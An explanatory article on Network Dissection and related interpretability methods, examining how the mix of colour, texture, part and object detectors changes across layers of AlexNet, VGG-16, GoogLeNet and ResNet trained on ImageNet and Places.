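# How concept types change across the layers of dissected convolutional networks

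## Layers, units and how a unit gets a concept label

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to recognise what is in an image by training on many labelled examples. The image passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new grids of numbers from the grids before it, and the last layers convert the result into an answer such as "bicycle" or "kitchen". The training labels specify only that final answer, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the layers in between respond to. For years they mostly did this by eye, gathering the image patches that activated a filter most strongly and judging what the patches had in common. This is slow for a network with thousands of filters. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the judgement by comparing every filter's response with a large collection of images whose regions were already labelled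 with concepts, then giving each filter the concept label that fitted best. Researchers can use these labels to count the kinds of things that filters respond to in layers near the input and in layers near the output.

### Convolutional layers and their units

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer contains a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of learned weights that covers, for example, 3×3 positions in every incoming grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called the filter's activation map. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. A *unit* is one channel of the layer, meaning one filter together with its activation map. A layer with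 256 filters therefore has 256 units and passes 256 maps to the next layer.

Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. Rectification replaces every negative value in a map with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large linear filter, and depth would add nothing. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a map. A 2×2 window that moves two positions at a time halves the map's height and width, and each remaining value covers a wider patch of the image.

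The *theoretical receptive field* of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect one value in its activation map. It grows with depth, and a small case shows why. Take two layers of 3×3 filters, moving one position at a time. A value in the second map depends on a 3×3 block of the first map. Each value at the edge of that block depends on its own 3×3 patch of the image, which reaches one pixel further out, so the second-layer value depends on 5×5 pixels. A third such layer brings the figure to 7×7, as Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, noted when they argued for stacks of small filters. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

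r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

The sum runs over the layers, k is the width of a layer's filter or pooling window, and the stride is the number of positions it moves at each step. For the two 3×3 layers, the formula gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Adding a 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 between them gives 1 + 2 + 1 + (2 × 2) = 8, because the second filter's steps are then twice as long on the original image. A unit near the input receives only a few pixels, enough for a colour or an edge but not for a whole bicycle. The formula gives only an outer limit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of that area.

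### Four networks and two training sets

Most of the evidence comes from four designs. AlexNet (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*) has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. VGG-16 (Simonyan and Zisserman) has thirteen convolutional layers of 3×3 filters in five blocks, each followed by a pooling step. GoogLeNet, or InceptionV1 (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *Going deeper with convolutions*), has 22 layers and runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side, then joins their outputs. ResNet (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*) adds the input of each small block of layers to the block's output. This shortcut made it practical to train networks as deep as 152 layers.

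The theoretical receptive field of the final feature maps differs between networks. Araujo and colleagues calculated a width of 195 pixels in a version of AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 1,507 in ResNet-152. The input images are typically 224 pixels wide, so every late unit in ResNet-152 could in principle draw on the entire image.

Researchers usually train these networks on ImageNet or Places. ImageNet contains photographs labelled by object. The challenge that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* made it the standard test of object recognition. Its usual training set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Places contains about ten million photographs labelled by kind of place. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, took its categories from words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place", such as bedroom,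 cliff or forest. Dissection studies often use two subsets: Places205, with about 2.5 million images of 205 kinds of scene, and Places365, whose standard version has about 1.8 million training images of 365 kinds.

How surprising a unit's label is depends on the training set. A network trained on ImageNet learns to classify dog breeds, so a late unit that responds to dogs may be detecting something close to an output class. A network trained on Places learns from scene labels such as "bedroom" and never sees the label "lamp". If one of its units responds to lamps, the network has learned to detect an object without being given object labels. Bau and colleagues show many such units on their project website, including units for trains, dogs and aeroplanes.

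### The labelled images

To name a unit, network dissection needs images in which every region is already labeled. Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections into such a dataset, Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), whose concepts fall into six types.

| Concept type | Classes | Average images per class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | flower |
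| Part | 234 | 854 | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | swirly |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pink |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but the usual figure for Broden is 1,197 concepts. The most likely reason for the gap is that some words, such as "door", can name both an object and a part, and the lower figure includes each word only once.

For most concepts, Broden has a mask that marks exactly the pixels belonging to the concept in an image, but scene and texture labels apply to the full image. Colour labels come from an automatic procedure that assigns one of eleven common colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "black" and "leg" (the merged set drops distinctions such as left and front).

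### From activation map to label

Each unit is scored on how well it outlines each concept in turn, as if it had been built for that task. Bau and colleagues compare this approach to how neuroscientists characterise a biological neuron by recording its response to known stimuli. The network needs no further training.

The procedure begins by running every Broden image through the network and recording the activation map of each unit. These maps contain graded values, and a mask needs a yes or no at every pixel, so the next step is a threshold. Each unit k gets its own, T, set so that its activation exceeds T at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

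P(activation of unit k > T) = 0.005

Giving each unit its own threshold makes units with very different activation ranges comparable. The thresholds are also strict. In the last block of VGG-16, the activation map for a 224-pixel image has 14×14 = 196 positions, so the top 0.5% averages about one position per image. The active positions are seldom spread evenly, and a selective unit will have several in some images and none in most.

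A map of 14×14 values is far coarser than a mask drawn on the image, so the method enlarges the map to the mask's resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring positions smoothly. It lines up each original value with the centre of its receptive field. Every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T belongs to the unit's active region. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, gives slightly different scores because it enlarges the maps with a different function.

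What remains is to compare the active region with the mask of every concept. The measure is *intersection over union*, or IoU: the area that the two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together. Writing M for the unit's active region in an image and L for the concept's mask,

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where both sums run over images. An IoU of 1 would mean that the unit is active on exactly the concept's pixels and nowhere else, and 0 that the two never overlap. The sums include only images that have at least one label of the same type as the concept, so a unit loses nothing on "lamp" for being active in an image whose objects nobody labelled.

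Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection consists of three images with object labels, and that the concept is "lamp".

| Image | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | Shared | Covered together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 1,500 | 600 | 2,100 |
| B | 300 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,300 |
| C | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3,500 | 600 | 4,900 |

The IoU is 600 / 4,900, or about 0.12. The method adds up the pixels across all the images before dividing, so the lamp that the unit missed in image B and the stray activity in image C both lower the score. Suppose the same unit also overlaps with the colour yellow on 300 pixels, and the two together cover 6,000. Its IoU for yellow is 0.05. The method keeps only the concept with the highest score, so it labels the unit "lamp".

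In the last step, a unit counts as a *detector* if its best IoU is above 0.04, as both scores in the example are. This threshold is low. If the active region and the concept have the same area, they need to share less than 8% of it to reach an IoU of 0.04. The threshold is still well above chance for a small concept, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score about 0.0025. Good matches score much higher, and the best of the examples on the Bau and colleagues website, a ResNet-152 unit for trains, scores 0.293. But the lamp unit above would pass comfortably even though 70% of its active area lies off any lamp. "Detector" therefore means only that the unit's best-fitting concept passes the threshold, and the unit may also respond to other things.

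This gives two totals for each layer. The number of detectors counts the units above the cut-off, and the number of *unique detectors* counts the different concepts those units match. Ten lamp detectors add ten to the first total and one to the second. In the results that MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, published for the conv3 layer of a network trained on Places, 101 of 384 units are detectors and they cover 38 concepts. Units for "skyscraper", "tree" and "wheel" fall just below the cut-off, with an IoU of about 0.03. Like every other unit, they have a best label, but they count towards neither total. A unit can also fall below the cut-off because Broden has no label for what it responds to.

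In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared units with the output of a second network trained to label pixels, instead of with the hand-labelled masks used in earlier work.

### The progression

Bau and colleagues applied the procedure to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and found that colour and texture concepts dominated in conv1 and conv2, while more object and part detectors appeared in conv5. The pattern held whether the network was trained to classify objects or scenes.

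This *progression*, the change in the mix of concept types from early to late layers, matched what the researchers expected, but five layers of one design are limited evidence for a general pattern. AlexNet is small and old, and networks with parallel filters, shortcuts or ten times the depth may not show the same progression. The counts also depend on the label set and the thresholds. Broden offers 584 objects and 11 colours as possible labels, and a different vocabulary, or thresholds other than 0.5% and 0.04, might give a different mix.

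*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version of the work, connects the order in which concept types appear across layers to "the compositional structure of the CNN layers", which should give deeper layers a greater capacity for visually complex concepts. Each late unit computes its response entirely from earlier units, so a late car unit might draw on units for wheels and windows. The labels alone cannot show whether it does, because dissection scores every unit separately and never examines the weights between them. The car unit could instead draw on dozens of earlier units with no recognisable label.

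## Concept types in the five layers of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues write that colour and texture "dominate" the early layers of AlexNet, which could refer to any of three measures. The *share* of a type is its percentage of the layer's interpretable units, those that people can describe. The *number of units* is the plain count. The number of *unique detectors* counts each concept only once. These measures can give different results because AlexNet's layers differ in width and because Broden has far more objects than colours. For example, a type's share can fall from one layer to the next while its number of units grows.

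### Crowd workers name the units

The earliest counts of units by concept type came from human descriptions. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to describe units in two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places205. The units came from conv3, conv4 and the pooling steps after conv1, conv2 and conv5, called pool1, pool2 and pool5. Pooling does not change the number of units, so pool5 has 256, as conv5 does.

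For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut down to the region that the unit responded to. The worker wrote down a common theme in any words they liked and marked the images that did not fit it. They then put the theme into one of six groups, which run from low-level to high-level:

- simple elements and colours, such as "horizontal lines" or "blue"
- materials and textures, such as "wood" or "square grid"
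- regions and surfaces, such as "road" or "grass"
- object parts, such as "head" or "leg"
- objects, such as "car" or "person"
- scenes, such as "kitchen" or "corridor"

To catch careless work, Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images with strongly negative scores. A worker had to mark all three as misfits before submitting.

The *precision* of a unit is the percentage of its images that the worker accepted as fitting the theme. The counts by group include only units with a precision above 75%, which was about 60% of the units in each layer. The doctoral thesis *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (Zhou, 2018), which also describes the study, gives examples from pool5 of the Places network. A "legs" unit had a precision of 96% and a "lamps" unit had 84%. The filter removed some units with a recognisable but inconsistent theme, such as "pool table" at 70% and "shrubs"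 at 54%.

In both networks, simple elements and colours were most common in pool1 and pool2, while conv4 and pool5 had more units for objects and scenes. In the plots in Zhou's thesis, the axis for simple elements and colours runs to 50% of a layer's units, the axis for objects to 20%, and the other four axes to 10% or 12%. Object units that passed the filter therefore made up at most a fifth of any layer.

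In the ImageNet network, which was trained on objects, object parts were most common around conv4 and less common in pool5, so they do not fit a simple progression from low-level to high-level concepts. The Places network had fewer object parts.

### Counts by layer and type

The journal version of network dissection has the most detailed figures, for an AlexNet trained on Places205. They cover interpretable units. Zhou and colleagues started with the 2014 study, in which people had written three descriptions of each unit, with a confidence rating. They kept the most common description, or the one with the highest confidence if the writers disagreed. Other raters then judged whether it fitted the images. A unit counts as interpretable if these raters agreed that the description fitted, whatever the unit's IoU, so interpretable units are not the same as detectors.

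This is a much easier test to pass than the IoU cut-off. In conv3, 247 of 384 units are interpretable, but only 101 are detectors in MIT CSAIL's results for a Places network. If the two networks are alike, well over half of the conv3 units that people can describe do not match any Broden concept closely enough to count as detectors.

The table gives the number of interpretable units of each type, with the share of the layer's interpretable units in brackets. Materials and scenes are combined into one count, which is the number of interpretable units left after subtracting the other four types.

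| Type | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 (63%) | 45 (36%) | 44 (18%) | 19 (7%) | 12 (6%) |
| Texture | 19 (33%) | 53 (42%) | 64 (26%) | 72 (28%) | 23 (12%) |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 (5%) | 17 (7%) | 16 (8%) |
| Object | 2 (4%) | 22 (17%) | 109 (44%) | 127 (49%) | 114 (59%) |
| Material or scene | 0 | 6 (5%) | 17 (7%) | 23 (9%) | 29 (15%) |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
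| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

This table includes units based on their human descriptions, but Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether the "type of description" they use to break down the counts refers to the human phrase or the automatic label. The types are those of Broden, so the six groups that crowd workers used in 2014 cannot have been carried over unchanged. The two object units in conv1 are consistent with either reading. They might suggest automatic labels, since a conv1 filter covers only 11×11 pixels, too few for an ordinary object, but a person could also describe a set of plain blue patches as "sky", which is an object in Broden.

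The share of interpretable units that detect colour or texture falls from 96% in conv1 to 78% in conv2, 44% in conv3, 35% in conv4 and 18% in conv5. In conv3, there are about as many object units (109) as colour and texture units combined (108). The largest shift is between conv2 and conv3, where the object share rises by 27 percentage points, more than in the two later steps combined.

In absolute numbers, colour units peak in conv2 and texture units in conv4, which has 72 texture units against 19 in conv1. Object units also peak in conv4, with 127 against 114 in conv5, although they make up the highest share of units in conv5. Conv5 has a third fewer units than conv4, so a concept type can lose units there and still make up more of the layer.

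Dividing the number of units of each type by all units in the layer, including those that nobody could describe, removes the effect of layer width without depending on how many units are interpretable. On this basis, colour falls from 38% of conv1 to 18%, 11%, 5% and 5% in the later layers. Texture accounts for 20%, 21%, 17% and 19% of the first four layers, then drops to 9% in conv5. The usual summary, in which colour and texture give way to objects, leaves out how much later texture declines.

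Part units make up less than a tenth of the interpretable units in every layer, and conv5 has seven object units for every part unit. Conv2 has 22 object units and no part units, although one might expect parts to appear before objects if the layers moved from textures to parts and then to whole objects.

Some of those early object units are probably simpler than the word "object" suggests, because Broden counts sky and grass as objects. Bau and colleagues' examples from the Places network include a conv2 unit for sky and a conv3 unit for grass, and the human descriptions of both agree with the automatic labels. A patch of sky or grass can be recognisable from its colour or texture alone. The crowd workers of 2014 had a separate group, regions and surfaces, for themes such as grass and road, which is one reason why their study found a smaller share of object units than the share in the table.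 Another reason is that the study left out every unit with a precision of 75% or less.

### Counting concepts instead of units

Bau and colleagues based their conclusion that colour and texture dominate the early layers on plots that count unique detectors. For each type, this count cannot exceed the number of concepts in Broden. The 36 colour units in conv1 can match at most 11 colours, and textures can contribute at most 47 concepts. The 114 object units in conv5 could in principle each match a different object and still leave most of Broden's objects unmatched.

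The ceilings bias the measure towards objects and against colour and texture. Suppose a layer had 100 colour detectors and 100 object detectors, and the object detectors matched 50 different objects. The layer would have 50 unique object detectors but at most 11 unique colour detectors, although it devoted the same number of units to each type. This bias makes the early lead of colour and texture more convincing and the late lead of objects less so. The share of interpretable units is better evidence for that late lead.

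The number of units that match the same concept varies between layers. In the talk that introduced the method, Bau and colleagues reported that 81 of the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places365 are object detectors. These cover only 40 different objects, or about two units per object. For example, two of the units respond to mountains, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. In MIT CSAIL's results for conv3, which cover all concept types, the ratio is closer to three units per concept.

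Units with the same label can respond to different things. In pool5 of the Places205 network, Zhou and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular kind of lamp, and the units for people differed in the size of the figures or in what the people were doing. Counting only unique detectors ignores these differences, while counting every unit includes any true duplicates.

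The number of detectors in a layer and the number of different concepts they detect can diverge as the layer gets wider. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, and conv5 gained many more detectors and detected many more different concepts. When they widened the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, the number of different concepts did not rise significantly. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more would not help it classify scenes. The number of units of a given type therefore partly reflects the layer's width, which is a reason to compare AlexNet's layers by shares rather than counts.

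### How often people accept the automatic labels

All of this assumes the labels are reasonably good. Zhou and colleagues tested them only on the interpretable units. Each rater saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and voted on whether a given word or short phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection. They appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which were which.

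| Phrases accepted as descriptive | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written phrase | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic label | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The human phrases score below 100%, even though an earlier round of raters approved them all. Their score shows how much raters disagree, so it is the fair standard for the automatic labels.

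The automatic labels do worst in conv1, where raters accepted 37% of them, or about 21 of the 57 interpretable units' labels. All but two of these units are colour or texture units. Raters therefore accepted about 19 to 21 of the 55 colour and texture labels (35% to 38%), depending on how many of the two object labels they accepted. They rejected nearly two thirds of the colour and texture labels in the layer where these types are most prevalent. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of conv1 units well.

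Bau and colleagues call the automatic labels in conv5 "comparable" to human descriptions, which is generous given a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap is also 20 points in conv2, so part of the improvement from conv2 to conv5 has little to do with the method: people also agree more easily on a phrase for late units. In conv1 the gap is much larger, at 45 points.

A poor label can still have the right concept type. For one conv1 unit in the Places network, the automatic label was "orange" and the human description was "color yellow", which are both colours. Another conv1 unit was labelled "veined", a texture, but people described it as "green". That mistake would count the unit as a texture instead of a colour, but it would not change the two types' combined share. In later layers, mistakes can affect the balance between low-level and high-level concepts. For example, a conv4 unit for windows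 received the texture label "chequered".

Errors in the automatic labels affect the earlier table only if its types come from those labels rather than from the human phrases. Even then, the possible error in conv5 is limited. Raters rejected about 56 of the 194 labels there. If all of those labels named another type when the unit actually detected a colour or texture, the two types would rise from 18% to 47% of the interpretable units. That is still far below their 78% in conv2, although the error rate in conv2 means that figure could be wrong too. Such an extreme error pattern is hard to believe, and crowd workers found the same broad trend in 2014 without automatic labels. The direction of the progression therefore seems reliable, but the exact percentages for the early layers are less certain.

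The test is also limited to units that people had already described, which leaves out 41% of conv1, 51% of conv2 and 24% of conv5. Some of those units may respond to something consistent that is hard to put into words. Neither the human descriptions nor the table shows where these units fall on the scale from colour to scene.

### Training on objects and training on places

The type counts so far come mostly from a network trained on Places to recognise scenes. An AlexNet of the same design trained on ImageNet to recognise objects behaves much like it in the early layers. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 photographs through both networks, roughly half from ImageNet and half from SUN, a collection of scenes. For each layer they picked the 100 images with the highest average activation. In pool2, 55% of these images came from ImageNet for the object-trained network and 47% for the scene-trained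 one. The networks differed clearly from conv4 onwards. In fc7, a fully connected layer near the output, the figures were 78% and 24%.

The concept types in the Places and ImageNet networks also differ most in the later layers. In conv4 and pool5, crowd workers assigned a larger proportion of the Places units to objects and scenes, while the ImageNet network had more units for simple elements, colours and object parts. Using dissection, Bau and colleagues similarly found more detectors for high-level concepts after training on scenes. Places365 had the most unique detectors, followed by Places205 and ImageNet.

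The network trained to name objects has fewer object units than the one trained to recognize scenes, which Zhou and colleagues explain by what each task requires. Objects are the components of a scene, so a network that has to tell bedrooms from kitchens benefits from detecting beds. They tested this with photographs in which people had outlined every object. They removed one object at a time, always the one whose removal least reduced the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last things left in 87% of bedrooms, the bookcase in 96% of bookstores and the paintings in 81% of art galleries. The network was clearly relying on these objects, but the test does not show that it relied on the pool5 units that people had named after them.

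Using 8,220 annotated SUN images, Zhou and colleagues also counted how often each object was the most useful one for recognising a kind of scene. The number of pool5 units that detected an object correlated with this count at 0.84, but with how often the object appeared in the images at only 0.54. So an object tends to have more units if it helps to tell scenes apart, and how common it is matters less. Zhou and colleagues count 115 of the 256 pool5 units as not detecting objects, and they do not rule out that textures or parts also contribute to the representation.

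ImageNet's categories similarly influence the units of the network trained on them. More than 100 of the classes are dogs, and the network's pool5 layer has 15 units for dogs and several more for their bodies and legs. Many of the parts that Bau and colleagues show from this network also belong to animals, such as a "muzzle" and a "head" in conv4 and a "leg" in conv5. These parts help distinguish breeds and species, which may be why part units are more common here than in the Places network.

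Zhou and colleagues also took networks trained on one dataset and continued training them on the other. When an ImageNet network was retrained on Places, conv5 units that had responded to dogs became detectors for waterfalls, horses and cows. When a Places network was retrained on ImageNet, many units became dog detectors. A unit's old and new concepts often shared colours or textures. For instance, the dog unit that became a waterfall detector had responded to white dogs.

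Within a single task, the mix of concept types in conv5 is fairly stable. Zhou and colleagues trained three more Places205 networks from different random starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors and of distinct concepts detected. The training method made more difference. Without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, conv5 gained texture detectors and lost object detectors, while accuracy fell only from 50.0% to 49.2%. A layer's depth therefore does not determine its concept types by itself, even when the design and training images stay the same.

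The researchers also followed conv5 through training to see whether its units detect textures before they detect objects. Object and part detectors started to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set. Some units changed labels during training, including two that first detected roads and later detected cars and aeroplanes. But Broden already classes roads as objects, and they found no sign that conv5 units repeat the order seen across layers by detecting textures or materials first.

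## How far the order holds in other convolutional networks

The progression can be stated in two forms, which need different evidence. The *weak form* is that object detectors become more common with depth. The *strong form* is that the concept types peak in order, with colour first, then texture, part and object.

AlexNet fits the weak form of the order at every step, and about half of the strong form. Colour has its largest share in conv1 and texture in conv2, but parts and objects both reach their largest share in conv5.

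To test the weak form in another network, researchers need object labels for an early layer and a late one. To test the strong form, they need labels of all four types for most layers, and few published studies of larger networks provide them.

### Four networks trained on Places365

The journal version of network dissection has the broadest comparison. Zhou and colleagues used Broden to label units at several depths in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places365. Because the training images and concept list were the same, differences between the networks should come mostly from their design. In all four, more object and scene detectors appeared in the higher layers. The weak form therefore holds in a network with parallel filters, in one with shortcuts and in one with many more layers than AlexNet.

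The comparison is much less informative about the strong form. It includes all five convolutional layers of AlexNet but only selected layers of the other three networks. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and ResNet-152 has about 150, so a type could rise and fall between two selected layers without the comparison showing it. Zhou and colleagues also limit their conclusion to objects and scenes, and do not claim that colour, texture and part detectors peak in a fixed order across the four designs.

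The strong form does not include scene detectors, but like object detectors, they generally become more common in later layers. In the AlexNet trained on Places205, the number of interpretable units that describe scenes is 0, 4, 15, 14 and 21 in conv1 through conv5. This is unsurprising, since the network is trained to name scenes.

Differences in width make layers harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues plot the number of unique detectors in each layer, but later layers tend to have more units, and so more chances to match a new concept. VGG-16's layers widen from 64 units to 512, and the last block of ResNet-152 has 2,048. When the researchers tripled the width of conv2 to conv5 in AlexNet, the number of unique detectors rose in those layers, although their position in the network was unchanged. A second plot divides the number of unique detectors by the number of units, but this probably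 overcorrects, because adding units eventually stops adding new concepts. Comparing concept types within a single layer is safest, because all the types are counted over the same units.

The best individual detectors sometimes come from layers before the end of the network. The project website of Bau and colleagues shows the units with the highest IoU for five kinds of object in three of the networks. In ResNet-152, these units are all in the final block. GoogLeNet has nine blocks of parallel filters, labelled 3a to 5b. Its best units for houses, dogs, plants and aeroplanes are in block 4e, two blocks before the last, and its best train unit is in 5b. In VGG-16, the second-best plant unit is in conv4_3, three convolutional layers before the last.

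Lower resolution may be part of the reason. GoogLeNet's activation maps shrink from 14×14 positions in block 4e to 7×7 in block 5b, and a coarser map outlines objects less precisely. But the final maps of ResNet-152 are also 7×7, and its best units score higher than GoogLeNet's for four of the five objects. Five hand-picked objects are too few to settle the question, but they do show that the best match for an object doesn't always improve as the number of object detectors grows in later layers.

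Zhou and colleagues also rank networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 comes first, followed by DenseNet-161 (in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They take this ranking as a sign that deeper networks are more interpretable. This claim is separate from the progression across layers, because it compares the last convolutional layers of different networks. The evidence for it is mixed, since VGG-16 has fewer layers than GoogLeNet but ranks above it, and has the most unique detectors per unit of all five.

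Training details also affect the number of detectors. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, to AlexNet, the number of detectors in conv5 fell significantly while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. ResNet-152 uses batch normalisation throughout and still has the most unique detectors, so the effect of a design choice on AlexNet does not predict the number of detectors in another network.

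### VGG-16 layer by layer

In a 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues dissected all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, rather than only selected layers. They took their concept masks from a pixel-labelling network and used a looser activation threshold of 1%.

They also replaced Broden's concept list with one of more than 1,800 concepts: 335 object classes, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. The new list has no textures or scenes. To find units that respond to only a portion of an object, the researchers divided each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted each half as a part. Four halves for each of the 335 object classes make 1,340 concepts, which leaves only about 110 for parts in the everyday sense, such as heads.

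The published counts for two layers of the last block are the number of different concepts that at least one unit matches.

| Concept type | Concepts in the list | Matched in conv5_1 | Matched in conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 335 | 28 | 51 |
| Part | 1,452 | 25 | 22 |
| Material | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Colour | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | | 70 | 93 |

Both layers have 512 units and 14×14 activation maps, so neither width nor resolution can explain the difference. With only two more convolutions, the number of object classes nearly doubles, and objects rise from 40% to 55% of the matched concepts. The last of the 13 layers matches the most object classes.

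Conv5_3 matches more than twice as many objects as parts, even though parts make up about 80% of the concept list, so the list does not obviously bias the result towards objects. A unit that responds to a whole bus gets the object label only if it scores higher on "bus" than on each of the bus's four halves.

At least one of these late labels also applies outside the dissection images. Unit 150 in conv5_3 matches aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the network had no training label for aeroplanes. The closest labels are places such as "airfield" and "hangar", and photographs of those places do not always include an aeroplane. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. A single threshold on the unit's peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

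The number of parts peaks in conv5_1, two layers before the number of objects does. The strong form predicts this order, which AlexNet lacks. However, the difference between the two layers is only three concepts, and the totals combine real parts with halves of objects. If a unit labelled "left half of a bus" is followed by a "bus" unit two layers later, this might mean only that the active region has grown to cover the whole vehicle, which is a smaller change than going from wheels to cars.

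The 2020 counts are even less useful for the early stages of the strong form. Without texture labels, they can't show whether texture follows colour. A unit that responds to stripes can only be labelled as a colour, material or object, or left unlabelled. Both layers match 8 of the 11 colours, but this count would stay the same even if the number of units for each colour fell from twenty to one. Colour may well decline in VGG-16, as it does in AlexNet, without the count showing it.

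### Labelling a ResNet-50 with words

All the results so far depend on outlining concepts in images and measuring overlap. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) label units without doing either. Their method uses CLIP, a type of model that converts images and text into vectors and places an image close to text that describes it.

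For each unit, they collect a few dozen of the images that activate it most and crop them to the region that matters for the unit. A version of CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the unit. They compare this average with the vectors for a long list of words and phrases, such as "striped texture", "emerald color" or "dog". The closest word or phrase becomes the unit's label, unless it fits barely better than an empty text. Finally, they sort the labels into categories that include colours, textures, animals, objects, animal parts, object parts, vegetation and food.

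Dreyer and colleagues applied this to ResNet50v2, a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet more extensively than the standard version. They labelled the units at the end of each of its four blocks. Textures and colours were relatively more common in the early blocks, and animals and objects in the later ones. Of the 2,048 units in the last block, they labelled 146 "dog", 34 "insect", 32 "food" and 31 "bird".

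The weak form therefore still holds when the network, training set and labelling method change. This supports it more strongly than another run of network dissection would, because an error in Broden's masks or in the IoU threshold could not have produced this result. The large number of dog units is consistent with the dog breeds among the ImageNet classes, as it was in AlexNet.

Four measuring points are too few to establish a four-stage order, and Dreyer and colleagues also have doubts about the labels in the early layers. To test the labels, they generated 40 pictures of each concept in the list with an image generator and recorded how strongly each unit responded. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the unit more than those of any other concept, and 0 if they activate it least. Randomly chosen labels scored between about 0.06 and 0.13 in the last block, depending on the concept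 list, and close to 0.5 in the first two blocks.

A random label can score that well when a unit responds about equally to most of the candidate concepts. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the concepts may not suit these early layers. Similarly, raters rejected most of the automatic labels in AlexNet's conv1. In both networks, the evidence that object concepts are common in late layers is therefore better than the evidence about what early units detect.

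Dreyer and colleagues also compared the last layers of four networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet50v2 has the same design as the standard ResNet-50 but was trained more extensively, and it had a larger share of animal units and a smaller share of animal-part units. For example, the standard network had a mop-like unit that it used for both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats resemble mops, while ResNet50v2 had a unit specific to Komondors. The balance between parts and whole objects in the same layer can evidently shift with the length of training.

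VGG-16 likewise had more high-level units in its last layer than the shallower VGG-13. This result deserves less weight because the method labels VGG networks less reliably. When Dreyer and colleagues used Broden's concepts, their labels for VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19 scored lower than those of two competing methods.

Other studies cover more types of network but report few counts. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) examines the question in vision transformers, while *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) covers convolutional networks that include ResNet50V2 and MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. The latter study generates images that activate a channel as strongly as possible. It describes a progression from edges and textures to objects, which agrees with the weak form, but it bases this description on visual inspection of the images.

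*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies Broden to *directions*, which are weighted combinations of units, in an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gave 291 detectors, 53% for textures and 20% for objects. The study's own method, which learns directions without concept labels, gave 953 detectors, 6% for textures and 80% for objects. The same network can therefore appear to contain mostly textures or mostly objects depending on which directions researchers label, so results also depend on the choice to label single units. This comparison is between sets of directions rather than layers, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the progression.

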